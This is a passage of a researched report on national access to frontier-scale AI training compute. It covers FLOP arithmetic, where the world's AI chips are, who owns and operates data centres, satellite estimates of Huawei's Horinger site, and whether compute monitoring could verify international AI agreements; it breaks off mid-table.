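# National access to frontier-scale AI training compute, and whether monitoring tested on smaller training runs can be extended to the frontier

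## Training compute, and what counts as frontier and intermediate scale

Training compute is the total arithmetic computers do to train an AI model. Researchers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two numbers. The largest publicly known training run took about 5×10^26 FLOP. A run of that size uses hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and most sites with that many are in the United States, with China a distant second. Some governments now restrict who may buy the chips, while others build, pool or lease their own capacity. Researchers have also proposed using the chips as a basis for international agreements on AI, because a large run occupies, for months, a lot of physical equipment that inspectors could check. They have tested their monitoring methods only in simulation or on up to a few dozen chips.

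### Chips, clusters and training runs

An AI chip is a processor designed to multiply large grids of numbers (matrices) quickly. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) decided which chips to count by checking for support for the short, low-precision number formats common in AI work, circuits dedicated to multiplying matrices, and memory fast enough to feed those circuits. Analysts usually convert chips into "H100-equivalents" (H100e) by comparing their computing speed with that of one H100, a chip made by the American company Nvidia.

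Training a large model on a single chip would take centuries, so operators connect thousands of chips into a cluster, where they constantly exchange partial results. Among the leading systems in Pilz and colleagues' dataset, the largest in January 2019 was a machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, with 27,648 chips. By March 2025 the largest was Colossus, a 200,000-chip system that Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis.

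A training run begins with a model whose parameters, its internal numbers, are more or less random. In the first stage, pretraining, software feeds the model text, compares its prediction of the next token (a word or piece of a word) with the actual one, and adjusts the parameters to make the correct token more likely. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the software reinforces whatever scored well. Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this second stage is where Anthropic's models learn to solve science problems, write code and behave as assistants. Training compute includes the computation used in both stages.

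With more compute, developers can train a bigger model, use more text, or both, which improves the model's predictions. Better prediction also brings new abilities. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, tracks one measure of prediction error across several generations of models. GPT-3.5, at about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could reason usefully step by step. OpenAI has seen strong abilities appear in cybersecurity and mathematics now that errors are below 0.8. Pachocki adds that nobody could have known in advance which ability would appear at which error.

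More compute helps when everything else is held fixed, but developers rarely hold everything else fixed, so the relation between compute and capability is loose. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese report on Kaplan's article, gives figures for several OpenAI models. GPT-4o and o1 both had a pretraining error near 0.904 and o3 had one of 0.902, yet they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on an index of general capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower error, 0.876, but scored only 137. Part of that gap presumably reflects compute spent on reinforcement learning instead of pretraining, and part reflects better methods. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* makes a similar point about xAI's Grok 4, which was pretrained on more data than any earlier model but which evaluators did not find markedly better than smaller rivals.

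Inference means running a finished model to produce answers. It competes with training for the same kinds of chips, often in the same buildings. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI hardware, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for inference and half for research and training. In 2024, most of its research and training compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. A company's chip count therefore greatly overstates the compute it puts into any one model.

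A national total in H100-equivalents (H100e) is also a poor guide to how many users a country could serve, though it gives a fair idea of what the country could train. H100e compare chips by peak arithmetic speed, whereas inference depends heavily on memory and on the links between chips. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, the institute found that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while peak speed grew 2.6-fold.

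### The arithmetic of a run

Four numbers fix the size of a training run:

**training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × time**

Peak speed is how fast the chip would run if it never had to wait for data. For an H100, it is about 10^15 FLOP per second in the 16-bit number format commonly used for training. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed the run achieves. It is below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other, and 40% is a reasonable working figure. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so one H100 contributes 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million, or roughly 3×10^21 FLOP, over a 90-day run. Multiplying this by the number of chips gives the run's total compute.

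| H100 chips, for 90 days at 40% utilisation | Training compute (FLOP) | Time 16 chips would need for the same work |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5×10^22 | 90 days |
| 1,000 | 3×10^24 | 15 years |
| 10,000 | 3×10^25 | 150 years |
| 100,000 | 3×10^26 | 1,500 years |
| 1,000,000 | 3×10^27 | 15,000 years |

Grok 4 provides a check on the formula. Epoch AI estimates that its training run took 246 million H100-hours (51 days on 200,000 chips), used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity and cost about $490 million. At peak speed, the chips would have performed nearly 9×10^26 FLOP in that time. Epoch AI estimates that the run used 5×10^26 FLOP, which implies utilisation of about 56%, higher than the table assumes. The difference matters little, because both estimates rest on rather vague public statements by xAI.

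An H100 performs twice as many operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, so two runs of equal length on the same hardware can differ by a factor of two in FLOP. Comparing a run with a fixed FLOP limit therefore requires knowing the number format of the operations counted.

A country with few chips can partly compensate by training for longer. Epoch AI calculates that runs beyond about nine months stop making economic sense, because a developer who starts later with better chips and methods would finish ahead. Nine months on 1,000 H100s gives about 9×10^24 FLOP, roughly a fiftieth of the compute used to train Grok 4.

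### The frontier in late 2026

Frontier scale means the scale of the largest training runs, or the largest clusters, at a given date. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 because of more chips working in parallel, longer runs and better processors. As of September 2026, over a year after Grok 4's release, its training run was still the largest that Epoch AI knew of. At the trend rate, the largest run a year after Grok 4 would have used 2.5×10^27 FLOP. Either companies have made such runs without disclosing them, or the largest runs have fallen behind the trend while developers used their chips for other work.

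Evidence for the latter came in December 2026. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier of capability, had each used less than 10^26 FLOP, and in many cases far less. He added that people tend to overestimate the compute behind Anthropic's models. One possible reason is the way outside estimates are made. When developers publish too little, Epoch AI has inferred a model's training compute from its benchmark scores, which overestimates the figure for any model that reached its scores with unusually little compute.

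Buildings are easier to measure than runs. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of large data centres from satellite images, permits and company statements, and finds that the record for a single site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. Some of the record-holders:

| Date | Site | User | Capacity (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | xAI (Anthropic since 2026) | 100,000 |
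| June 2025 | New Carlisle, Indiana | Anthropic | 300,000 |
| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta | OpenAI, Microsoft | 370,000 |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle, Indiana | Anthropic | 690,000 |
| May 2026 | Prometheus | Meta | 760,000 |
| November 2026 (latest estimate) | Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 1,500,000 |
| January 2028 (projected) | Hyperion | Meta | 3,700,000 |

The trend rests on ten uncertain observations. When the institute added random errors of a plausible size, the fitted growth ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold a year. Still, the trend's projection of about 1.3 million H100e for November 2026 is close to the 1.5 million that Epoch AI now estimates for Colossus 2, the Memphis site of SpaceXAI (xAI's name since it joined SpaceX). Pilz and colleagues studied the ten leading systems at each date from 2019 to 2025, not just the record-holder, and found slower growth of 2.5-fold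 a year.

By the formula, 1.5 million H100s could perform almost 5×10^27 FLOP in 90 days, about nine times the Grok 4 run. This is an upper limit for a single site, and actual runs would probably be much smaller. An operator need not use a whole data centre as one training cluster, even where all the servers share a network, and Colossus 2 has several users. The estimate can also be too low, because a company could join several campuses for one run, though developers have so far shown this only below frontier scale.

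### Intermediate scale as a moving band

"Intermediate" describes runs that are ten to several thousand times smaller than the largest but still large enough to produce a general-purpose language model. In late 2026 that means roughly 10^23 to 10^26 FLOP. Under the table's assumptions, a run at the bottom of this range takes about 32 H100s for 90 days, and one at the top takes about 32,000 for the same period. A university department might manage the smaller run, but the larger is a major national project.

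The band moves because the frontier does. GPT-4, at roughly 2×10^25 FLOP, was a frontier model in 2023 but would now fall well within the band. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that by December 2025 one site could complete over twenty runs of that size every month. In February 2025, Grok 3 became the first model known to pass 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI has projected that about thirty will have done so by the start of 2027, which now looks high given what Anthropic disclosed. If lawmakers or negotiators set a limit at a fixed number of FLOP, its position relative to the frontier will therefore change each year.

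Anthropic's disclosure also shows why frontier compute and frontier capability should be distinguished. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used intermediate-scale compute. A LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), called this really bad news for agreements that rely on checking compute, because if a capable model needs so little, clusters too small to monitor may soon be able to train dangerous ones. Vladimir Nesov, who writes on the economics of model training, replied that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities require. He guesses that the first version of Claude Fable, Anthropic's strongest public line, took about 3×10^26 FLOP. If methods developed since then make training three times as compute-efficient, matching that model would still take around 10^26 FLOP, or some 32,000 H100s for three months.

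These are an outsider's guesses, and Nesov's earlier figure for another Claude line, Opus 4, was about four times too high. But the reply seems right that an agreement has to track the compute needed for a given ability, which falls as methods improve and may be far below that of the largest training run at the time.

### What it means for a country to have compute

People use "national access" to mean that chips are located in a country, that the country's companies own chips anywhere in the world, or that its companies and researchers rent time on somebody else's chips. Whether a country has access to a particular data center can depend on which meaning is used.

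Epoch AI lists Nscale, a British company, as the owner of the computing capacity at the Sines data centre on the Portuguese coast, and Microsoft as the user. The site had about 32,000 H100e in April 2026, and Epoch projects 470,000 by late 2027. A national count could correctly credit all of this capacity to Portugal by location, to Britain by ownership or to the United States by use. Portugal has leverage because it can tax the site, inspect it or cut its power, but the site's location gives Portuguese researchers no right to train models there.

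Rental is also significant, since OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, nearly all of it in other companies' data centres, and Anthropic has since agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 from a direct competitor. However, a tenant keeps access only as long as the contract and the export rules of the supplier's government allow. Rented chips therefore count for less than chips on its own territory when a state assesses what it could train in a crisis, but they count in full when it assesses what others might train.

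### Monitoring and verification

Monitoring means collecting signals about what chips are doing, for example by metering the power draw of a row of servers for six weeks. Verification also requires establishing that a stated claim about the chips is true, to the satisfaction of a party that does not trust the operator. If the operator claims that those servers only answered users' questions, the meter's record may fit that claim. The verifier will still want to know whether the operator tampered with the meter, whether a training run could have produced the same record, and whether the operator has a second building elsewhere.

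Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide verification into checks on declared and undeclared compute. For compute that the operator has declared, the verifier must confirm that the models were produced as described and have the properties the rules require. For undeclared compute, the verifier must confirm that the known data centres are fully accounted for and that there are no hidden ones. They describe six ways of gathering evidence, including security features inside chips, devices attached to chips, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. They judge that the methods relying on people could be ready soonest, and that an operator could probably get round the technical ones until much more research is done. The remedies they suggest include pilot programmes and red teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to defeat a method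 before an adversary does.

Baker and colleagues consider only the use of thousands of chips for several months. By the formula, 3,000 H100s running for 90 days perform about 10^25 FLOP, so even a system meant for "large-scale" compute would reach well into the intermediate band.

An early monitoring pilot needs a cluster of modest size, an operator willing to let outsiders attach instruments to it, and little enough commercial pressure that an interruption does no great harm. A public research centre in a middle-sized country can offer all of that, but most such countries have nothing near frontier scale. The companies that do have frontier-scale compute use their chips heavily and guard their methods closely. Yet an agreement would exist chiefly to check those companies and their governments because, as Baker and colleagues point out, a state may refuse to limit its own AI development unless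 it can trust that its rivals are doing the same. Colossus 2 has the capacity of nearly a hundred thousand sixteen-chip testbeds, and most of the countries best placed to run such a testbed have no cluster near that size on which to try the method next.

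## Where the world's AI chips are

No public register shows which country each AI chip is in, and cloud companies keep the number of chips at each site confidential, so researchers estimate national totals from customs declarations, announcements of new clusters, company accounts, and cloud providers' lists of what customers can rent in each country. Nearly every estimate puts the United States far ahead. For other countries, including China, estimates can differ several-fold, mostly because the researchers counted different things.

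### Customs records

The newest estimate comes from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection that has included a database of chip imports since October 2026. Epoch combines customs records with data on domestic production, which matters mainly for China because chips made and sold there don't appear in customs records. It estimates that about 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States, about 10% in China, and the remaining 18% in all other countries.

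Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100e worldwide by the end of 2025. If these shares held at that date, the United States had about 14 million, China 2 million and everyone else 3.6 million. Epoch AI's separate work on smuggling also implies a Chinese total of about 2 million. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, gives a figure of 2.8 million, but that includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and it claims to be right only to within a factor of ten.

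Customs data are hard to use for locating AI chips because no customs code is specific to them. The one usually used covers processors of every kind. According to OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows*, world imports under that code fell from $356 billion in 2022 to $304 billion in 2023, even though Nvidia's AI sales more than quadrupled that year. The leading importers in 2023 were Hong Kong, China, Singapore and South Korea. Hong Kong re-exports much of what it receives, so using these figures to measure AI compute would overstate its share. The figures also miss the many AI chips shipped inside finished servers, which have a separate code.

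Trade records can look odd even for a country that makes many chips. South Korea buys more semiconductors from the United States than it sells there, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work?* (2025). Two countries may also record different amounts for the same trade. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with smuggling. Whatever the cause, researchers have to decide which government's figure to use, and their choice changes which country billions of dollars of chips are counted in.

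### Lists of clusters

Another approach is to look for the clusters themselves. Pilz and colleagues searched company announcements, existing rankings of supercomputers and news reports in English and Chinese, and collected 825 entries. They then dropped possible duplicates, doubtful cases, systems that were too small and 113 clusters that did not yet exist. The United States had about 75% of the computing power in the remaining 470 clusters in March 2025, and China had about 15%. Epoch AI, which maintains the dataset, gave the same shares for May 2025.

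Much of the apparent disagreement with the customs estimate about China comes from the choice of unit. Pilz and colleagues calculated the shares from speed in 16-bit arithmetic, in which the American total was just under five times the Chinese one. They also gave totals in H100e of 850,000 for the United States, 110,000 for China and 50,000 for the European Union. By that measure the American lead is nearly eightfold and China's share is about 10%, the same as in the customs data. The results differ because H100e compares chips by their speed in the fastest number format they support, up to the H100's 8-bit speed. A chip without 8-bit arithmetic therefore counts for half as much as its 16-bit speed would suggest, and China's clusters evidently contained more such chips.

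Measured in H100e, though, the American share of the dataset rises to roughly 80%, further from the customs figure of 72%. This is probably partly because companies publicize their largest sites, most of which are American, more than the smaller ones they run abroad, whereas customs records include the chips at both.

Coverage is the larger weakness. Pilz and colleagues estimate that their dataset includes 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, but coverage varies widely by chip and company. It includes between 20% and 37% of all H100s, but under 4% of Google's own chips (TPUs) and about 2% of the chips Nvidia designed for sale in China. It covers 43% of Meta's capacity, 10% of Amazon's and none of Apple's. Pilz and colleagues still trust the national shares, because an outside estimate of China's total capacity suggests that they found 10–20% of it too. But the sample is small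 enough that one new entry can noticeably change the distribution. China's share of the dataset rose to about 40% at the start of 2022 and then fell to 15%, and they are unsure whether its actual share of world capacity changed in the same way.

Any such list also goes out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that pace, chips sold in the past twelve months provide around three-fifths of the computing power of all chips ever sold, and a list from early 2025 misses most of the computing power that now exists.

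### Planned campuses in national rankings

Some rankings put the United Arab Emirates second in the world, but the figure in at least one of them appears implausible. That ranking, on the data graphics site Voronoi, gives the United States 39.6 million H100e, the Emirates more than 23 million and China 400,000. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100e were running in the whole world at the end of 2025. The ranking also lists only about 188,000 chips for the Emirates, so each would have to equal more than 120 H100s on average. Google's TPUv7, a recent and powerful chip, equals about 2.3.

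Epoch AI's raw cluster table explains the numbers. It lists planned clusters alongside operating ones, and a reader who adds up the column for capacity without filtering it gets nearly the same totals as the ranking:

| Country | Capacity in the ranking (H100e) | Planned projects in the cluster table (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | over 23 million | 22.5 million: two entries in Abu Dhabi, for 2029 and 2030 |
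| Saudi Arabia | over 7 million | 7.1 million: two phases at Neom and one project by the state-backed company Humain, for 2028 to 2031 |
| South Korea | 5.1 million | 5.1 million: one 3-gigawatt data centre, for 2028 |
| India | 1.2 million | 1.1 million: one site of Reliance Industries in Gujarat, for 2027 |

The planned entries are guesses. Epoch AI estimated 20 million H100e for the larger Abu Dhabi project from the announced 5 gigawatts of power, assuming 2030 chips, and noted that the result was very rough. The smaller entry is described as part of the same campus, so the sum may count some chips twice. The American total is also uncertain, because it seems to include a rumoured Meta campus of 20 million H100e that Epoch AI marked as unlikely.

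China ranks so low because hardly any information exists about its plans, so the ranking compares what China had with what other countries hope to have. Federal Reserve staff (2026) handled the same data more carefully by charting existing and planned clusters separately, leaving China out of the chart of planned clusters, and labelling its figures for existing clusters as lower bounds.

### Owners and users

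A chip's location is a poor guide to who decides how it is used. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. The United States hosts a similar share, 72%, but this is a coincidence, since the five companies have many data centres abroad and other firms own chips in the United States.

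To estimate ownership, Epoch AI takes total sales of each type of chip from manufacturers' accounts and divides them among buyers using company disclosures, analysts' reports and news of large orders. It repeats the calculation many times with different plausible inputs to get a range. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google, the largest owner, has about 5 million H100e, a quarter of the world total, most of it in TPUs that Google designs for itself. Chinese companies together own just over 5%. That is about half the share that the customs method estimates is located in China, and smuggled chips, which the ownership figures omit, would account for much of the gap.

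A manufacturer may book a sale months before anyone switches the chip on, so more chips have been sold than are in use. About 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025 if the delay is one quarter, or about 12 million if it is two.

The five companies that train the best-known models used an estimated 6.1 million H100e at the end of 2025, or 38% of the 16 million total. Besides OpenAI's 1.7 million, Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind used about 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. The estimate for DeepMind could be off by more than half, since Google does not publish how it divides its chips between the laboratory, cloud customers and its other products. Even with the longer delay, the five would have had only about half of the chips in operation. The rest ran advertising and recommendation systems, smaller developers' models,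 and work in fields such as biology and robotics.

An agreement that inspected only the five leading developers would leave more than half of the world's AI compute unexamined, based on 2025 figures. That share may shrink, because OpenAI's compute quadrupled in 2025 while the world's tripled. Epoch AI considers a simple case in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with a fifth of the world's compute, and their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples. They would have two-fifths after two and a half years and about four-fifths after five. These rates are unlikely to hold that long, since chip production would have to keep tripling every year.

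### Countries that host no training chips

Cloud companies publish lists of what customers can rent in each "region", a group of data centres offered as one unit. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins used these lists in *Compute North vs. Compute South* for a census of the largest providers. They sorted countries into "Compute North", which host chips suited to training models, "Compute South", which host only chips better suited to running finished models, and "Compute Desert", which host neither. They were interested in regulation, because a government can most easily impose its rules on AI systems when the chips are on its territory.

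The census records where chips are available but not how many there are. As TIME noted in its report on the study, each region counts once, whatever its size. The census covers only graphics processors (GPUs, the type Nvidia makes), so it leaves out Google's TPUs. It also excludes companies' private clusters and state supercomputers, because nobody can rent those from a public cloud.

ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) summarises a later University of Oxford analysis, which found that 32 countries host data centres with the kind of compute needed for advanced AI development, while more than 150 have none. India had at least five such data centres and Japan at least four, while Africa and South America had almost none. American and Chinese companies ran over 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work.

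### Who runs data centres outside the United States

A foreign government may have legal authority over a data centre on another country's soil. International law allows a state to regulate its own companies when they act abroad, as well as what happens on its territory. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) studied how often this authority over companies abroad might apply to data centres. They searched for projects in 193 countries, using an AI search tool to find sources and then checking these by hand. They found 775 existing or planned projects, worth $360 billion, in 123 countries and identified the operator of each. The operator is the company that runs the site or sells cloud services from it, and may not be the owner.

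| Nationality of operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Domestic | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Unknown | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies run fewer than a fifth of the projects, but these include many of the most expensive. Where the operator is known, American companies account for about three-quarters of the investment. The large unknown share is partly due to planned projects, which may not have announced an operator, so domestic control could be greater than 11%. Richardson and colleagues mention India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa as places with over $10 billion of projects and no identifiable American or Chinese operator. American export rules may still apply there, since every AI project for which the researchers could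 find the type of GPU used an American design.

They also estimate how much of the world's compute the United States could claim authority over. They take an outside estimate that 54% of capacity is on American soil, add 48% of the remaining 46%, and get 76%. This is shaky because it uses spending as a measure of compute and because public information on Chinese projects is scarce. But newer figures give a similar answer. If 72% of AI compute is in the United States, and American firms operate 56% of the 18% that is in neither the United States nor China, the total is 82%.

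A legal claim of this kind is weaker than control, because the host government can also make a claim on the same building and, as at Sines, has physical power over it. An inspection scheme could rely on either the legal claim or the host's physical control. For much of the world's compute outside China, the United States or one of its partners holds each of these powers.

The review also gives some idea of how reliable announcements are. About 12% of the projects had a serious setback reported in the press, such as a delay, a cancellation or trouble finding customers. The rate was 36% in Russia and 30% in Malaysia and Pakistan. Other setbacks may have gone unreported, and many of the projects were still young when data collection ended in 2024.

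### How many countries could carry out a large run

None of these sources directly shows how many countries have enough chips for a frontier run or an intermediate one, but together they can be used to set some bounds. Under the assumptions used earlier (90 days at 40% utilisation), a run as large as Grok 4's needs about 160,000 H100s. The hardware for xAI's Colossus cost an estimated $7 billion for 200,000 chips, or $35,000 per chip, which gives a rough hardware cost for each size of run.

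| Training run | H100s needed for 90 days | Approximate hardware cost | Countries with one large enough site | Countries with enough chips in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP (bottom of the intermediate band) | 32 | $1 million | Probably at least 32 | Probably at least 32 |
| 10^26 FLOP (top of the band) | 32,000 | $1.1 billion | At least 3: United States, China, Portugal | At least 3, probably many more |
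| 5×10^26 FLOP (Grok 4) | 160,000 | $5.6 billion | United States; China with a longer run | United States, China and at most 22 others (end of 2025) |

The United States has several data centres with well over the capacity needed for a frontier training run at a single site. China could probably also complete such a run at one site, but it would take longer. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has a capacity of about 105,000 H100e, roughly 7% of that of Colossus 2, and would need about four and a half months. This estimate assumes that the Chinese chips reach 40% utilisation, which is uncertain because their software is less mature than Nvidia's. A campus in the Gulf may also be able to host a frontier run if construction goes to plan.

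At most 22 countries other than the United States and China could have 160,000 H100e each, counting all of a country's sites together, because the total outside those two countries is 3.6 million. The true number must be lower, since reaching 22 would require a perfectly even division. In the European Union, for example, Pilz and colleagues found 50,000 H100e, which scales up to between 250,000 and 500,000 in early 2025 after allowing for what they missed. At most three of the 27 members could then have had 160,000 each. Stocks have grown a lot since, so more countries will have passed 160,000, but the largest clusters have grown as well.

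A country can also have enough chips in total but far fewer at any one site. To combine them, the government would have to take them from their present users, many of them foreign cloud customers, and connect distant buildings into one cluster. Pilz and colleagues note that Google and OpenAI have reportedly trained large models (Gemini 1.0 and GPT-4.5) across several sites, so training across sites is possible. A government would probably find it harder, because different companies would have equipped the buildings with different chips and networks.

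The intermediate band is so wide that its top and bottom need separate answers. At the top, Portugal qualifies because its Sines data centre is large enough, although the chips there serve Microsoft. Other countries surely qualify too, but the cloud census does not list sizes, and most of the projects that Richardson and colleagues reviewed did not publish a chip count. At the bottom, 32 chips would fit in a single room. The Oxford figure of 32 countries is almost certainly too low here, because it omits university and small private clusters, and nearly any state could afford a million dollars of hardware.

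A country with no suitable chips can also rent them. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that in November 2026 about a fifth of China's compute was in data centres abroad. A research group in a "Compute Desert" country needs only a few dozen rented chips and an internet connection for a small intermediate run. The run would take place in the host country, where an inspector could reach the hardware, but the finished model would go to a country that appears in none of these counts.

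## China's compute: the Huawei data centre at Horinger and the other sources of supply

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, runs one of the country's largest data centres at Horinger, near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the site had a capacity of about 81,000 H100e in August 2026, with 170 megawatts of power for the servers. That was about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Memphis, which Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* put at 1.1 million H100e in the same month. Colossus 2 has grown since then. Epoch AI had no access to Horinger, so its estimate is an example of how much outsiders can learn about a data centre without the operator's help.

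### One building at a time

Builders began clearing the land in October 2023, and the site has grown in steps.

| Date | Building opened | Total capacity (H100e) | Power for servers (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Building 1 | 19,000 | 42 |
| May 2026 | Building 4 | 41,000 | 87 |
| August 2026 | Building 5 | 81,000 | 170 |
| December 2026 (projected) | Building 2 | 104,000 | 216 |
| February 2028 (projected) | Building 6 | 141,000 | 351 |

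A training run the size of Grok 4's would take about six months using the three Horinger buildings open in August, compared with four and a half months at the capacity projected for December. In early 2028, Horinger would still have less than 4% of the capacity projected for Meta's Hyperion.

At least one Chinese site is larger. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes a campus elsewhere in Inner Mongolia with about 123,000 H100e of Huawei chips. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, may use the campus. Epoch AI expects it to reach 388,000 H100e in the third quarter of 2027, about a quarter of what Colossus 2 has now. According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, a Spanish article on Epoch AI's research, Huawei's sister campus at Wuhu could have about 151,000 H100e by the end of 2027.

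Chips, rather than electricity, seem to limit the size of these sites. Horinger needs about 2.1 kilowatts per H100e and Colossus 2 about 0.85, so Huawei uses roughly two and a half times as much power for the same peak speed. China can supply that power but, as Xataka's headline puts it, lacks the chips.

### How to measure a data centre from outside

Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates the power available to a data centre's servers from its cooling equipment. Almost all the electricity that servers use turns into heat, and a modern AI data centre produces so much that the cooling equipment usually has to stand outside or on the roof. Analysts use satellite images to identify the type of cooling unit, count the units and measure their fans. A statistical model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products converts these measurements into a cooling capacity. Analysts then divide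 that capacity by an allowance for other sources of heat, such as lighting and power supplies, to get the power available to the servers. At a Google site in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each implied 210.5 megawatts of cooling, which almost exactly matched a permit.

At Horinger, this method gives 286 megawatts for the first four buildings with heavy cooling. Epoch AI compared that with the capacity of the substation, about 304 megawatts, and of the backup generators, about 230. It then assumed that servers fill only 76% of the racks, the reported rate for the surrounding district, which lowers the estimates to about 216 megawatts for the four buildings and 170 for the three that were open in August.

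Satellite images don't show which chips are inside, so Epoch AI inferred them from Huawei's sales, allowing for a delay between sale and installation. It estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. A 910C has about 76% of the peak speed of an H100, so the two types together come to roughly 81,000 H100e.

The images also help to date each opening. Satellite cameras record different colours at slightly different instants, so a spinning fan leaves coloured smears. In March 2026, Building 4 had cooling towers, but a crane still stood over it and no water vapour was visible. By May, its fans were turning and cars were parked in front, so Epoch AI counted it as open. For Building 2, Epoch AI relied on a local-government notice of a completion filing in September and allowed three more months for installing servers.

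Epoch AI expects four out of five of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For Horinger, that uncertainty alone gives a range of 58,000 to 113,000 H100e. Misidentified equipment can cause larger errors. The model once produced an unrealistic estimate of 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin because analysts had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. A wrong guess about the chips could be just as serious, since 170 megawatts would run about 200,000 H100e at the efficiency of Colossus 2. Huawei is unlikely to have filled its own site with Nvidia chips, but at other sites the owner is often less obvious.

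Horinger is also a fairly easy case, because Huawei announced the site and local officials publish its milestones. By contrast, some Amazon buildings have no obvious external cooling, and sites below 100 megawatts are easy to miss. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's working AI capacity, with a range of 30% to 79%. Governments using satellite images to check on each other would also have to agree on how to interpret them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI's published method doesn't explain in detail how to do this.

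Above all, the method cannot show what the chips are running. Spinning fans and water vapour are signs that the servers are producing heat, which they do whether they are training a model or answering users' questions. A site may also have several users, as Colossus 2 does, and Epoch AI notes that the contracts are often secret. Satellite images could therefore help show whether a state has declared all its large data centres, but checking a limit on training would take evidence from inside them.

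### What Horinger could train

If all 81,000 H100e worked as one cluster for 90 days at 40% utilisation, they would perform 81,000 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds, or about 2.5×10^26 FLOP. This is half the compute used to train Grok 4 and more than ten times the compute used to train GPT-4. The formula applies to Huawei's chips without correction, because the 910C also has about 76% of the H100's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic.

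Real runs would probably be much smaller, partly because Huawei's chips achieve less of their peak speed than Nvidia's. Researchers at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, found that a 910C performed about 60% as well as an H100 in practice, which would reduce the result to about 2×10^26 FLOP. Huawei's less mature software is a particular handicap in large runs, where it has to divide the work among thousands of chips and keep them synchronised. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but couldn't complete a run, even with help from engineers Huawei sent, and went back to Nvidia.

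Huawei also has little public record of training at this scale. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) reports that, as of July 2025, Huawei's disclosed training runs had used only several thousand chips each. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, has since claimed to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether that claim is technically plausible. If it is true, a Chinese company has already trained a single model on nearly half as many chips as Horinger holds.

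Huawei may not want to use the site this way in any case. The buildings are in separate zones, other work would have to stop for three months, and the Chinese government has encouraged companies to use domestic chips mainly for inference. But even half the chips, running at 20% utilisation, would perform about 6×10^25 FLOP in 90 days, three times the compute used for GPT-4.

### Huawei's production

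Horinger's chips are only a small part of China's supply. ChinaTalk broke its total of 2.8 million H100e down by source:

| Source | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
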